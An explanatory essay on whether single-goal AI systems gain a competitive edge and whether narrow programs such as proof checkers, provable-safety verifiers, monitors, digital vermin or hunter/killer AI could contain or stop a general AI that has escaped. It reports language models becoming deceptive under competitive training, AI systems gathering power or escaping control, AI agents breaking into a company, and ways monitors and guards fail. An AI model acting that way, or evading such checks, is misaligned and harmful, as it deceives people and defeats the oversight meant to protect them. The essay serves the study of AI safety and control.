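A machine with one final goal still has to divide its resources among many activities. The paperclip maximiser needs mines, power stations, research and defence, and in a direct conflict it would face the same choices about dividing its effort as any other general system. Its only advantage is that it saves the resources other agents spend on things they value for their own sake, such as art, holidays and looking after the old.

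A paperclip maximiser uses no resources on other goals, but making paperclips doesn't help it compete either. It can't build another factory with steel it has already made into paperclips. If it wants as many paperclips as possible in the end, it should make hardly any until it has finished expanding. An agent that wants to write poetry is in the same position, and only an agent that values expansion itself has nothing to postpone.

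A single goal may also be more stable. Bostrom argued that an agent with a clear top goal has a reason to keep it, since changing it would make achieving it less likely. People have many competing drives and may have no top goal, so the argument may not apply to them. Over a long enough period, an agent that never changes its goal might gain an advantage over agents that do. However, Bostrom recommended the same structure for a benevolent machine, with friendliness to people as its top goal. Friendliness covers many things that people care about, so a machine can have a stable goal without narrow values.

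### The case that single-minded agents win

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), Bostrom asked what would happen if people could upload themselves, meaning run a detailed copy of their brain as a computer program. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers could grow much faster than the economy, until most of them earned barely enough to keep running. Small savings would then decide who survived. He described two ways this could go wrong:

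- Uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, for arithmetic, language or personal decisions, until a rich and complex society contains no conscious beings.
- The workers stay conscious but give up humour, love, games and art for endless dull labour, because those who kept such interests were less productive.

Agents who still enjoyed life might lose all their resources and die out, or they might survive in the same numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom considered the second outcome a disaster too, because their joyless competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. He thought only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could reliably prevent such a disaster. A singleton could tax the joyless agents and subsidise the others, whereas a single country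 that tried this would fall behind its rivals.

Bostrom wanted to undermine the assumption that evolution leads somewhere good, not to claim that any of this would happen by default. He also doubted that the less efficient agents would necessarily lose a war over resources, because intelligent agents, unlike plants competing for light, can form alliances. If they could commit permanently to an alliance, some agents with richer values might join the winning side and be safe from then on.

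The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, extended the argument to competition in general. When competitors have a chance to get ahead by sacrificing some other value, "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out" (quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*). He gives the example of a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, less $1 for every farm that lets its waste into the lake, and a filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farmers use filters, each earns $700. If one farmer removes his filter, he earns $999 and the others drop to $699. Every other farmer has the same incentive, and if they all remove their filters, nobody earns anything.

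A farmer who cares only about profit will probably remove his filter first, and he does better than his neighbours at every stage. But his advantage over them disappears once they copy him, and he ends up with $0 instead of $700. A rule requiring filters would have made even him richer.

Alexander accepted that spare resources, physical limits and coordination between people limit such traps, but worried that technology would weaken these protections. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that he assumed people were 100% selfish, and that kindness can win if they are only 95% selfish. This may be true of people, but it is less reassuring about machines, which developers could make as selfish as they liked. Competition is also rarely as fierce as the argument requires. Many companies survive for decades while wasting far more than their most efficient rivals.

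Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applied natural selection to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, some inheritance, and differences in how successfully the variants spread. AI meets these conditions because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and keep the ones that sell. Hendrycks expects companies and armies under pressure to hand more and more decisions to whichever systems get results. Systems that deceive people or gather power for themselves could then spread without anyone planning it.

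There is some experimental evidence of this kind of pressure. Batu El and James Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*). The models became more persuasive and more deceptive, even when instructed to be truthful. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Real customers can complain, stop buying or sue, so the experiment may overstate the long-term benefit of deception.

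Hendrycks, El and Zou give reasons to expect less scrupulous systems, but these systems may have as many goals as a person. Selection favours whatever spreads, so a machine that spent its income on making paperclips would do badly in the market Hendrycks describes, however single-minded it was.

### Spending 1% now or later

Suppose that two agents start with equal resources, which grow by 5% a year. The single-minded one reinvests everything. The other also cares about art, and each year it spends 1% of all its resources on it. After *n* years it has 0.99ⁿ times as much as its rival, whatever the growth rate. The table gives its share of their combined resources, along with two milder policies:

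| Years | 1% of all resources, every year | 1% of each year's growth | Nothing until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.8% | 48.8% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.65% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 38.3% | 50% |

After 1,000 years, an agent that spends 1% of its resources every year is almost as badly off as if it had gone extinct. An agent that spends only 1% of its growth falls behind much more slowly, because its growth rate drops from 5% to 4.95%. If the art lover waits 1,000 years and then spends 1% of its resources at once, its share falls from 50% to only about 49.7%. It can also buy about 23,000 times as much art that year as it could if it had spent 1% every year.

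The losses in the table also depend on growth never ending. Growing by 5% a year for 1,000 years would multiply an agent's resources by about 1.5 × 10²¹, but the agent would run out of matter long before then. Once neither agent can grow, an agent that spends resources no longer falls behind its rival in growth, although it might still lose what it has if it neglects its defences.

Carl Shulman used deferral and limits to growth in a post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagined two civilisations that start to colonise space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed and create the happy lives after reaching the most distant galaxies.

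The Eudaimonians' only unavoidable disadvantage would be having to carry instructions for what to do afterwards. A probe that can build copies of itself in another star system already has to carry an AI and an enormous amount of technical information. The extra instructions might add one part in a billion to that information, and the machinery would be far heavier than the data. Shulman guessed that the probe might be slower by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, much less than the differences that meteorites and uneven gaps between stars would cause.

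This handicap is too small to matter, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable. In an infinite universe without this limit, it would eventually be decisive. Over a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would surround them.

The economist Robin Hanson had described how competing colonists might "burn the cosmic commons", for example by dismantling solar systems to move slightly faster. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would do some of this early on, when extra speed still won them new territory, and stop as the reachable universe filled up. Hanson commented that he agreed, provided the colonists were patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else first. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone pointed out in reply that programming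 self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

The plan also requires the Eudaimonians' values to survive the journey. Shulman expected error-correcting codes and comparisons between copies to prevent nearly all accidental changes to a probe's instructions. Bostrom agreed about copying errors but thought learning, growth or new combinations of abilities might change an agent's values unpredictably. Another commenter worried that colonists might need to use all their resources for defence. Shulman answered that interstellar distances are very large, and that colonists who felt threatened could at least use their resources quickly. The argument is therefore weakest where opponents are close together and attack each other, the situation LeCun had in mind.

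### Copying the single-minded agent's strategy

Suppose that unaligned AI systems, whose goals people don't share, control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide their resources into 99 equal parts and use each part the way the AI systems use theirs. Each part should then gain about as much influence as the AI systems do, so people would end up with about 99% of the total influence.

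The AI researcher Paul Christiano examined the premise behind this reasoning in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The premise is that whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence over the distant future, people with similar resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide how to use later. "Stealing" is a game theory term for copying.

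If the assumption holds, having a single goal gives almost no competitive advantage. But Christiano meant it as something to assume for the sake of an argument, and he listed many ways it could fail, including these:

- People may not manage to build capable AI that works for them, in which case they can't carry out the strategies they want to copy.
- An AI could threaten to kill people, who are physically fragile, and might not be vulnerable to the same threat.
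- People's values may drift over time, or an AI may manipulate them.
- People care about the near future as well as the distant future, so they spend resources that an AI would invest.

Christiano thought that people's concern for the near future might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. If people devoted only half of their 99% to the distant future, they would compete with 49.5 units against the AI's 1 and still have about 98% of the total. If they devoted only 5%, they would have about 83%. This calculation treats their spending on the near term as a single deduction at the start. If they keep spending the same fraction of their resources every year, the first column of the table above is a better guide.

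Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, was more worried about this in the comments. He argued that people might realise on reflection that they should have given the distant future much more weight, and by then even a one-time loss could have cost them much of the universe's potential value. He also doubted that people could copy a subtle strategy they didn't understand. Christiano replied that the AI working for people would know as much as unaligned systems about which resources were useful, so people wouldn't have to work this out themselves. This reply depends mostly on people building an AI that they can trust with the job. Christiano accepted a further exception, which was that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

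### Could something without general competence cause a catastrophe?

A catastrophe doesn't require a machine as capable as the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom (2009) thought the gravest threats of this century included designed viruses and weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, which would build devices at the scale of molecules. A designed virus might, for example, spread as easily as influenza and be as deadly as HIV.

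Causing a catastrophe is different from taking the victims' place. Bostrom used the example of a plague that kills all mammals, and is therefore fitter than they are, to show that fitness has nothing to do with goodness. But a virus that can live only in mammals would die out with them, having killed every human without being able to run a farm or a data centre.

A self-replicating machine might last longer if it could run on sunlight and common minerals. Whether it spreads depends on how many working copies each machine makes before something destroys it. If the average is 2, one machine has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. If defenders reduce the average to 0.9, a thousand machines shrink to about 350 after ten generations. The defenders have to keep the average below 1 wherever the machines can operate, but they don't have to find every machine.

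General competence helps the defenders do this, because they can study the replicator and change their methods. According to Bostrom, the replicator's designers could encrypt its control system so that almost any random change would destroy it. That would prevent it from evolving into something they didn't intend, but also from adapting to a new defence. A replicator that can mutate may eventually get past the defence, but only by trial and error. It would need more intelligence to spread through very different environments, which is why Shulman assumed his space probes would carry AI.

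Some systems would have more of the necessary skills than a virus but fewer than a paperclip maximiser. Bengio argues that an AI could be a major threat without being "completely general" or better than people at everything. A system that was good with language but useless at robotics could pay or manipulate people to act for it, and criminals might carry out well-paid jobs without knowing that their employer was an AI. But the dangerous skills he lists include strategy, persuasion, developing new technology and hacking. A system with all of these would be broad by most standards, even if it couldn't do physical tasks such as folding laundry. Bengio also thinks that the risk grows as a system becomes more intelligent in more areas.

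A simple agent might still defeat a general AI indirectly. As long as the AI depends on people to run power stations, repair cables and make chips, a biological virus that killed enough people would eventually shut it down.

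## Can a narrow system keep a general one contained?

A narrow system can contain a general one if everything the general system does has to pass through it and it can recognise an acceptable output without understanding how the general system produced it. Mathematical proofs meet the second condition very well, but most actions in the physical world don't. Two theoretical results leave some room for containment, although they seem to rule it out.

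### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The law is that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must correct. If there are *D* kinds of disturbance and *R* possible responses, the number of different outcomes *O* satisfies

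*O* ≥ *D*/*R*, or equivalently log *O* ≥ log *D* − log *R*.

Suppose there are 12 kinds of day, which without cooling would leave a room 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 11 degrees too warm. A cooler has three settings, which remove 0, 4 or 8 degrees. With the best setting for each day, the room still ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm, so 12/3 = 4 outcomes remain. No other three settings can leave fewer outcomes, because at least one setting has to be used for four or more kinds of day, and it gives a different temperature on each. To reach the target every day, the cooler would need 12 settings.

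This seems to mean that a narrow guard would fail. A general system can take an enormous number of actions, but a guard that can only allow or block an action has two responses. If the general system had a million possible actions, the formula would leave at least 500,000 outcomes.

But the formula assumes that the same response to different disturbances gives different outcomes. This is true of the cooler but not of a barrier. Insulation that blocked all the heat would keep the room at the right temperature on all 12 kinds of day, without any settings. Similarly, when a guard blocks an action, the outcome is the same whatever the action would have been. Ashby knew this and gave the example of a tortoise's shell, a passive block that reduces many different blows and bites to almost nothing.

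Operators can use the same idea to make a general system's outputs easier to supervise. If the system may write 1,000 words using a vocabulary of 10,000, it can produce 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ different texts, and nobody can examine them all in advance. If it may only choose which of 16 approved drugs a laboratory should test next, people can make sure beforehand that none of the 16 answers would do serious damage. The drawback is that the system can't propose a new drug.

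Ashby and Roger Conant later proved the good regulator theorem, often summarised as saying that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. The model can leave out nearly everything, so the theorem doesn't require a guard to be as complicated as the general system. The cooler, for example, has to represent how warm the day is, but not the weather that made it warm.

### The proof that no program can detect all harm

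*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) argues that the limits of computing make containment impossible. Its proof starts from the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

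Alfonseca and colleagues then reasoned as follows:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can examine any program and its input, and always correctly answers whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, with no connection to the outside world, and then carries out some action that harms people.
3. The new program reaches the harmful action only if *T* stops. It therefore harms people if *T* stops and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
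4. Give the new program to Harm. Its answer reveals whether *T* stops.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and concludes that nobody can compute whether such a machine is safe.

The proof is valid, but it applies equally to a narrow guard, a superintelligent one, and a person following a fixed procedure. Similar limits apply to ordinary questions. By Rice's theorem, a related result, no program can determine for every program whether it is a password checker that accepts exactly one password. Programmers still write reliable password checkers, because they only have to understand the one they are writing.

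Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with "busy beavers", small programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. They noted that about 40 programs of one very simple type looked as if they would run forever, but nobody had proved it. No general method exists for deciding whether a program will stop, but in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases of that type and checked the result with a proof assistant.

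Every real computer also has finite memory, so in principle a guard could follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is impractical because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than any machine could work through.

### Refusing whatever the guard can't verify

The important weakness in Alfonseca and colleagues' argument is their definition of containment. They called a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. A guard that blocks everything never permits harm, but it fails this definition because it also blocks harmless actions.

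Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is pessimistic about controlling AI, noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that they had proved their result only for arbitrary programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) similarly points out that the undecidability of the halting problem doesn't prevent a program from giving correct answers for some inputs. A guard can therefore allow the actions it can prove safe and refuse everything else, including actions it runs out of time to check. If its proofs are sound, its only mistakes are refusals of harmless actions.

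The Linux operating system contains a guard of this kind. Users can load small programs into the most sensitive part of the system, but a component called the eBPF verifier examines each one first. It accepts a program only if it can show that the program will finish and will stay within its permitted memory. For years it rejected nearly all programs with loops, although most loops are harmless, and programmers still sometimes have to rewrite a correct program until the verifier accepts it. The verifier has also had bugs that attackers could exploit, so its guarantee depends on its own code being correct.

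Refusing unverified actions becomes less practical when harmless actions are hard to verify. Suppose a general system proposes 1,000 harmless actions a day and the guard can verify 60% of them. People then have to review the other 400 or do without them. Reviewing all 400 at five minutes each would take 33 hours a day, enough work for at least four people. Their employer may eventually tell them to approve actions without reading them properly, or may remove the guard.

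Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted guards but rejected them. Engineers can formally verify some programs, such as those that schedule trains, but only by tightly limiting the programs and their inputs. The researchers argued that a superintelligent machine couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change under such limits, because it would need powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as its input.

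This is a serious objection to verifying the machine itself, but less so if the guard checks only its output. A general system could do any amount of unrestricted thinking inside a sealed computer and submit its answer in a form that a simple program can check. Its usefulness would then depend on which problems have answers that can be checked this way.

### Proof checkers

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is correct, whether the answer came from a child, a criminal or a superintelligence.

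Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are harder to check. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales' proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees at a leading journal could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

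Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a programming language that makes such checks possible. It treats each mathematical statement as a type, which describes the kind of object a piece of code produces, and a proof as a program that produces an object of that type. Lean checks the proof by checking that the program fits its type. For example, if one line establishes *A* and another establishes that *A* implies *B*, Lean confirms that the two *A*s match and accepts *B*.

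A small part of Lean called the kernel does this final check. The rest of the software, and any person or AI that helps to write the proof, can make mistakes without endangering the result, because the kernel rejects any proof that contains an invalid step. The kernel is small enough that other programmers have written independent versions, which reduces the risk from a bug in any one of them. It is an extremely narrow system that can't discover an interesting theorem or have a conversation.

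On 6 October 2026 OpenAI demonstrated what such a checker can handle. It released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased general model had produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take more than 14 years of full-time work.

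Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related ones (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but worried about those without Lean proofs (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

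Putting a proof into Lean has become easier because general models can now do the translation. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an early version of its Astra model, which also wrote the Lean proofs. Quartz reported that none of the ten proofs contained "sorry", the Lean keyword that stands in for a missing step. OpenAI said that in September its model took about 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The general system therefore does the hard work of making its own output checkable, and the narrow system checking it can stay simple.

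### What a proof checker leaves open

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it does. Suppose somebody wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but defines "prime" as any whole number above 0. Then 10 = 1 + 9 counts as an example. The theorem is true under that definition and Lean would accept the proof, but it wouldn't establish Goldbach's conjecture. Someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

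*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines a different gap, between a proof in ordinary language and its Lean version. In one test, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for the true theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean's check therefore confirmed the theorem but not the argument the researchers had supplied.

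Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. In one step, the written paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean version proves something weaker. In another step, the bound and the method both differ. They claimed only that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong.

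This probably matters more to mathematicians than to someone who only wants a guard. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does represent a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If the code states the theorem correctly, it is enough for anyone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but not for anyone who wants to build on an intermediate result in the paper.

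Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, and that the task is even harder than the halting problem. The answer to Alfonseca's proof applies here too, because mathematicians don't need a method for every text when they can examine the one statement they care about.

A proof checker such as Lean protects people only from false mathematics. It can't check whether a theorem is important, new or wise to publish. A correct proof that a widely used encryption method is easy to break could do a great deal of damage, and Lean would accept it like any other correct proof.

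### Proving that an action is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes extending this kind of check to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
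- A verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is correct. The proof may show only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

General AI systems could help write all three and find the proofs. A small, narrow system could do the final check, as with Lean.

Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. The world model is that one unit of insulin lowers the patient's blood sugar by at most 3 millimoles per litre, and the specification is that blood sugar must never fall below 4. If the level is 10, a dose of *u* units is safe when 10 − 3*u* is at least 4, so the guard allows up to 2 units. The guard can do this calculation no matter how clever the system proposing the dose is.

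The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. Suppose the patient has just been running, and each unit of insulin now lowers their blood sugar by 4. The approved dose of 2 units brings it down to 2, which is dangerous, even though the proof contained no mistake. The specification is also incomplete, because a pump that never delivered insulin would satisfy it while the patient's blood sugar rose to a dangerous level. Adding an upper limit solves this, but someone has to foresee the problem first.

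Doctors have studied insulin for a century and know which two limits matter. A general system that can run a business, design molecules and write to millions of people could cause harm in far more ways, and a specification would have to cover all of them. Writing that specification is the main obstacle to provable safety. Ashby's law applies again, since a guard that tries to recognise each kind of harm separately needs a rule for every one.

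El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who favour specialised systems partly because engineers can specify them precisely, identify two limits to specification. Some tasks are too complex to write down. They cite the conjecture that many tasks have no formal description shorter than a million lines of code, and point out that the European Union's 144-page AI Act does not come close to formally defining what it requires. For other tasks, it is hard to agree on a specification. People who fully understand a social media post may still disagree about whether a moderator should remove it, and no amount of computing would resolve their disagreement.

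Their answer to both limits is to specify how people will decide. No country has a formula for the right punishment for every crime, but constitutions set out who makes the law and how they can change it. The WeBuildAI project did something similar for a charity that distributes donated food, giving donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity itself a say in the algorithm that chose who received each donation. This is a sensible way to make a specification legitimate, but the specification can still be incomplete, and a guard still needs an answer when a general system proposes something that nobody considered.

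Neither limit applies to some useful properties, because they concern the computation and not its effects. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let a powerful computer prove to a much weaker one that it carried out a calculation correctly. A company might use them to prove that it trained a model only on data it had a legal right to use, without revealing the data. But a proof that a computer ran a particular program is not evidence that the program's advice was good.

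Narrow systems are most promising as guards where people can describe the hazard in a few lines. A railway interlocking system can keep two trains off the same stretch of track without information about why a human or AI controller is trying to move them. Many such guards could constrain a general system, each covering one hazard, but nobody has shown how to tell when the list of hazards is complete.

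### A broad guard with no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without trying to bring them about. One part would form theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Used as a guard, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that chance was too high.

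Such a system would be non-agentic, meaning it has no goals of its own, but it would not be narrow. To judge whether an experiment could start an epidemic, it would have to understand biology, laboratory practice and human error. Bengio told The Guardian in 2025 that such a guardrail needs to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. This requirement is much more demanding than the one Lean's kernel has to meet, because without a formal specification of harm, the guardrail has to work out what counts as harm from a general understanding of the world.

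Keeping several theories could make the guard more cautious. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to theories on which an action is harmless, and 1% to a theory on which the action has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The risk of disaster is 0.5%, so a guard with a limit of 0.1% would block the action even though the most probable theories predict no harm.

The limit on the risk of serious harm per action has to be very low if the agent acts often. If an agent takes 100 independent actions a day, each with a 1% chance of serious harm, there is a 63% chance of at least one serious harm on the first day. With a limit of one in a million, the risk over a year could still reach about 3.6%. Estimates that small are hard to test because such harm is so rare, and the guard has to block any action for which there isn't enough evidence to support such a low estimate.

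Researchers are studying how well weaker AI models can monitor stronger ones. The results are encouraging for some tasks but fall well short of guaranteeing that the monitoring will work.

If a Scientist AI were the guard, people could ask it about harm in ordinary language instead of writing a million lines of specification. They would still have to agree on what they meant by harm and how much risk to accept. They would also have to trust its answers, which no small program could check, and keep it from becoming an agent. Its owner could turn it into one simply by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer.

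## Could specialised programs stop a general system that has escaped?

Nobody has built a specialised program that can hunt an escaped general system, and the most detailed assessment of the idea so far called it highly speculative. Since the 1970s, programmers have occasionally released worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, to remove other worms. The results were mixed, and the worms being removed couldn't learn. When agents run by OpenAI broke into another company in July 2026, people stopped them with ordinary security tools and some help from general AI models.

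### RAND's three options

Michael Vermeer assessed possible countermeasures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), written for the American research organisation RAND. He considered only the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and imminently threatens huge numbers of people and the survival of the US government. He included only actions that the United States could take alone and at short notice, which ruled out cutting the power to particular data centres. He also left out attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

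One option is to set off nuclear warheads high above the ground, which creates electromagnetic pulses that can burn out electronics below. Vermeer estimated that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A metal building without windows cuts the pulse's strength to a tenth, so many data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

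Another option is to shut down the internet. The easiest target may be the directory that converts website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the US. But a program can store the numerical addresses instead of using the directory. Physically disconnecting the main exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and some traffic would still travel by other routes. Even a complete shutdown would only isolate the copies of the AI from one another. People would still have to remove every copy and organise that work without the internet.

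The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue AI. Vermeer calls these "tool AI", meaning narrow models with little or no ability to pursue goals on their own, and describes two designs.

### Digital vermin

Vermeer credits the idea of digital vermin to Edward Geist, a colleague at RAND. These programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing time on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They wouldn't have to understand the AI, or even find it. Vermeer compares them to an invasive pest in an ecosystem and to programs that criminals plant on other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

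Suppose a hospital's computer divides its time equally among all running processes, of which 10 belong to the rogue AI and 10 to the hospital. If 180 vermin processes start up, the AI's share and the hospital's share each fall from 50% to 5%, so their work takes ten times as long. The AI may be able to move its work to a computer that the vermin haven't reached, but the hospital probably can't.

The vermin would need to break into new computers and stay there. Vermeer thinks it is reasonable to assume they could, because a rogue AI this dangerous would presumably have the same skill already. They would also have to modify themselves fast enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them, and he is much less sure they could do that. A sufficiently capable AI might adapt faster than they do, or secure the computers it controls before they arrive.

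Ideally, people would have a kill switch to remove the vermin after the crisis. Vermeer treats it as optional, partly because stopping the AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and partly because the AI might discover the switch and use it. Without one, people might defeat the AI and then find the world's computers full of self-modifying programs that had survived because they were hard to remove.

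### Hunter/killer AI

A hunter/killer AI would spread from computer to computer to look for and delete copies of the rogue AI. Like the vermin, it would have to be good at breaking into computers. It would also have to defeat an adaptive opponent with a lot of computing power while staying under human control or reliably sharing people's aims. Vermeer suspects that nobody could build one that does both. Tight restrictions may cause it to lose to an opponent that has none, but without restrictions it may become a second rogue AI. People could use another AI system to supervise it, but that might also hold it back.

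The hunter's main advantage would be computing power. A government could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have only what it could get from hacked devices. LeCun assumed equal resources, so the hunter would be in a stronger position than he described, but only if more computing power makes it better at its job.

Removing every copy of a rogue AI is also very hard. If there are 10,000 copies and the hunter has a 99% chance of removing each one, about 100 will survive. If the survivors double in number every day, there will be 10,000 again within a week. To have a 99% chance of leaving no survivors, the hunter would need to have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing each copy. The surviving copies may also be the ones it was worst at finding, so a second attempt could be less effective than the first.

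Like LeCun's attacker, a program able to hunt down an escaped system would probably need too many skills to count as narrow. The obvious way to build one today would be to tune a general model for hacking. A program that spreads by itself and decides what to delete also hardly fits Vermeer's description of a tool with restricted agency.

Vermeer concluded that tool AI appeared "relatively more likely to be effective" than the pulses or the shutdown, but that both tool AI designs were highly speculative and carried risks of their own. He suggested layering the options, for example sending in tool AI first, then shutting down parts of the internet to stop the rogue AI from spreading again, and keeping the pulses as a last resort. Tool AI would have to go first because a hunter that travels over the internet can't travel after a shutdown. Since even a combination might fail, he put more weight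 on planning with other countries in advance and on preventing such a crisis.

### Worms that removed other worms

In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the American company BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a teasing message. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself, and then wrote Reaper, which moved through the same network deleting Creeper. Reaper seems to have worked and to have done no lasting damage, although the surviving accounts give little detail. The task was easy because the network was tiny, nobody was defending Creeper, and Creeper couldn't change.

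In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. About a week later an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's repair. The programmer also set Welchia to delete itself the following year. Welchia did clean some computers, but it searched for new ones so aggressively that it clogged networks. It slowed a network belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps, disrupted check-in at Air Canada and held up visa checks at the State Department. Blaster couldn't adapt by itself, but people released altered versions of it, and it was still infecting computers months later.

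In 2016 a worm called Mirai took over many cameras, routers and other household devices, which its operators used to overwhelm websites with traffic. That October, researchers discovered Hajime, which spread through similar devices and closed some of the routes that Mirai used to get in. It displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat", or well-meaning hacker, and nobody caught it attacking anything. In 2017 the security company Kaspersky counted nearly 300,000 devices running it. But restarting a device removed Hajime and left the device as vulnerable as before. Mirai's authors had also published its code, so other people wrote versions that got in by different routes. Hajime itself was a risk too, because its anonymous author controlled the devices running it and could have changed their purpose at any time.

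These cases suggest that a simple program can find and remove another program without understanding much about it. They are poor evidence about a rogue AI, because Creeper, Blaster and Mirai stayed the same until a person rewrote them. That gave the programmers who wrote Reaper, Welchia and Hajime time to study them. People took days or weeks to write a new version of Blaster or Mirai, but a general system that writes software well might do the equivalent in minutes.

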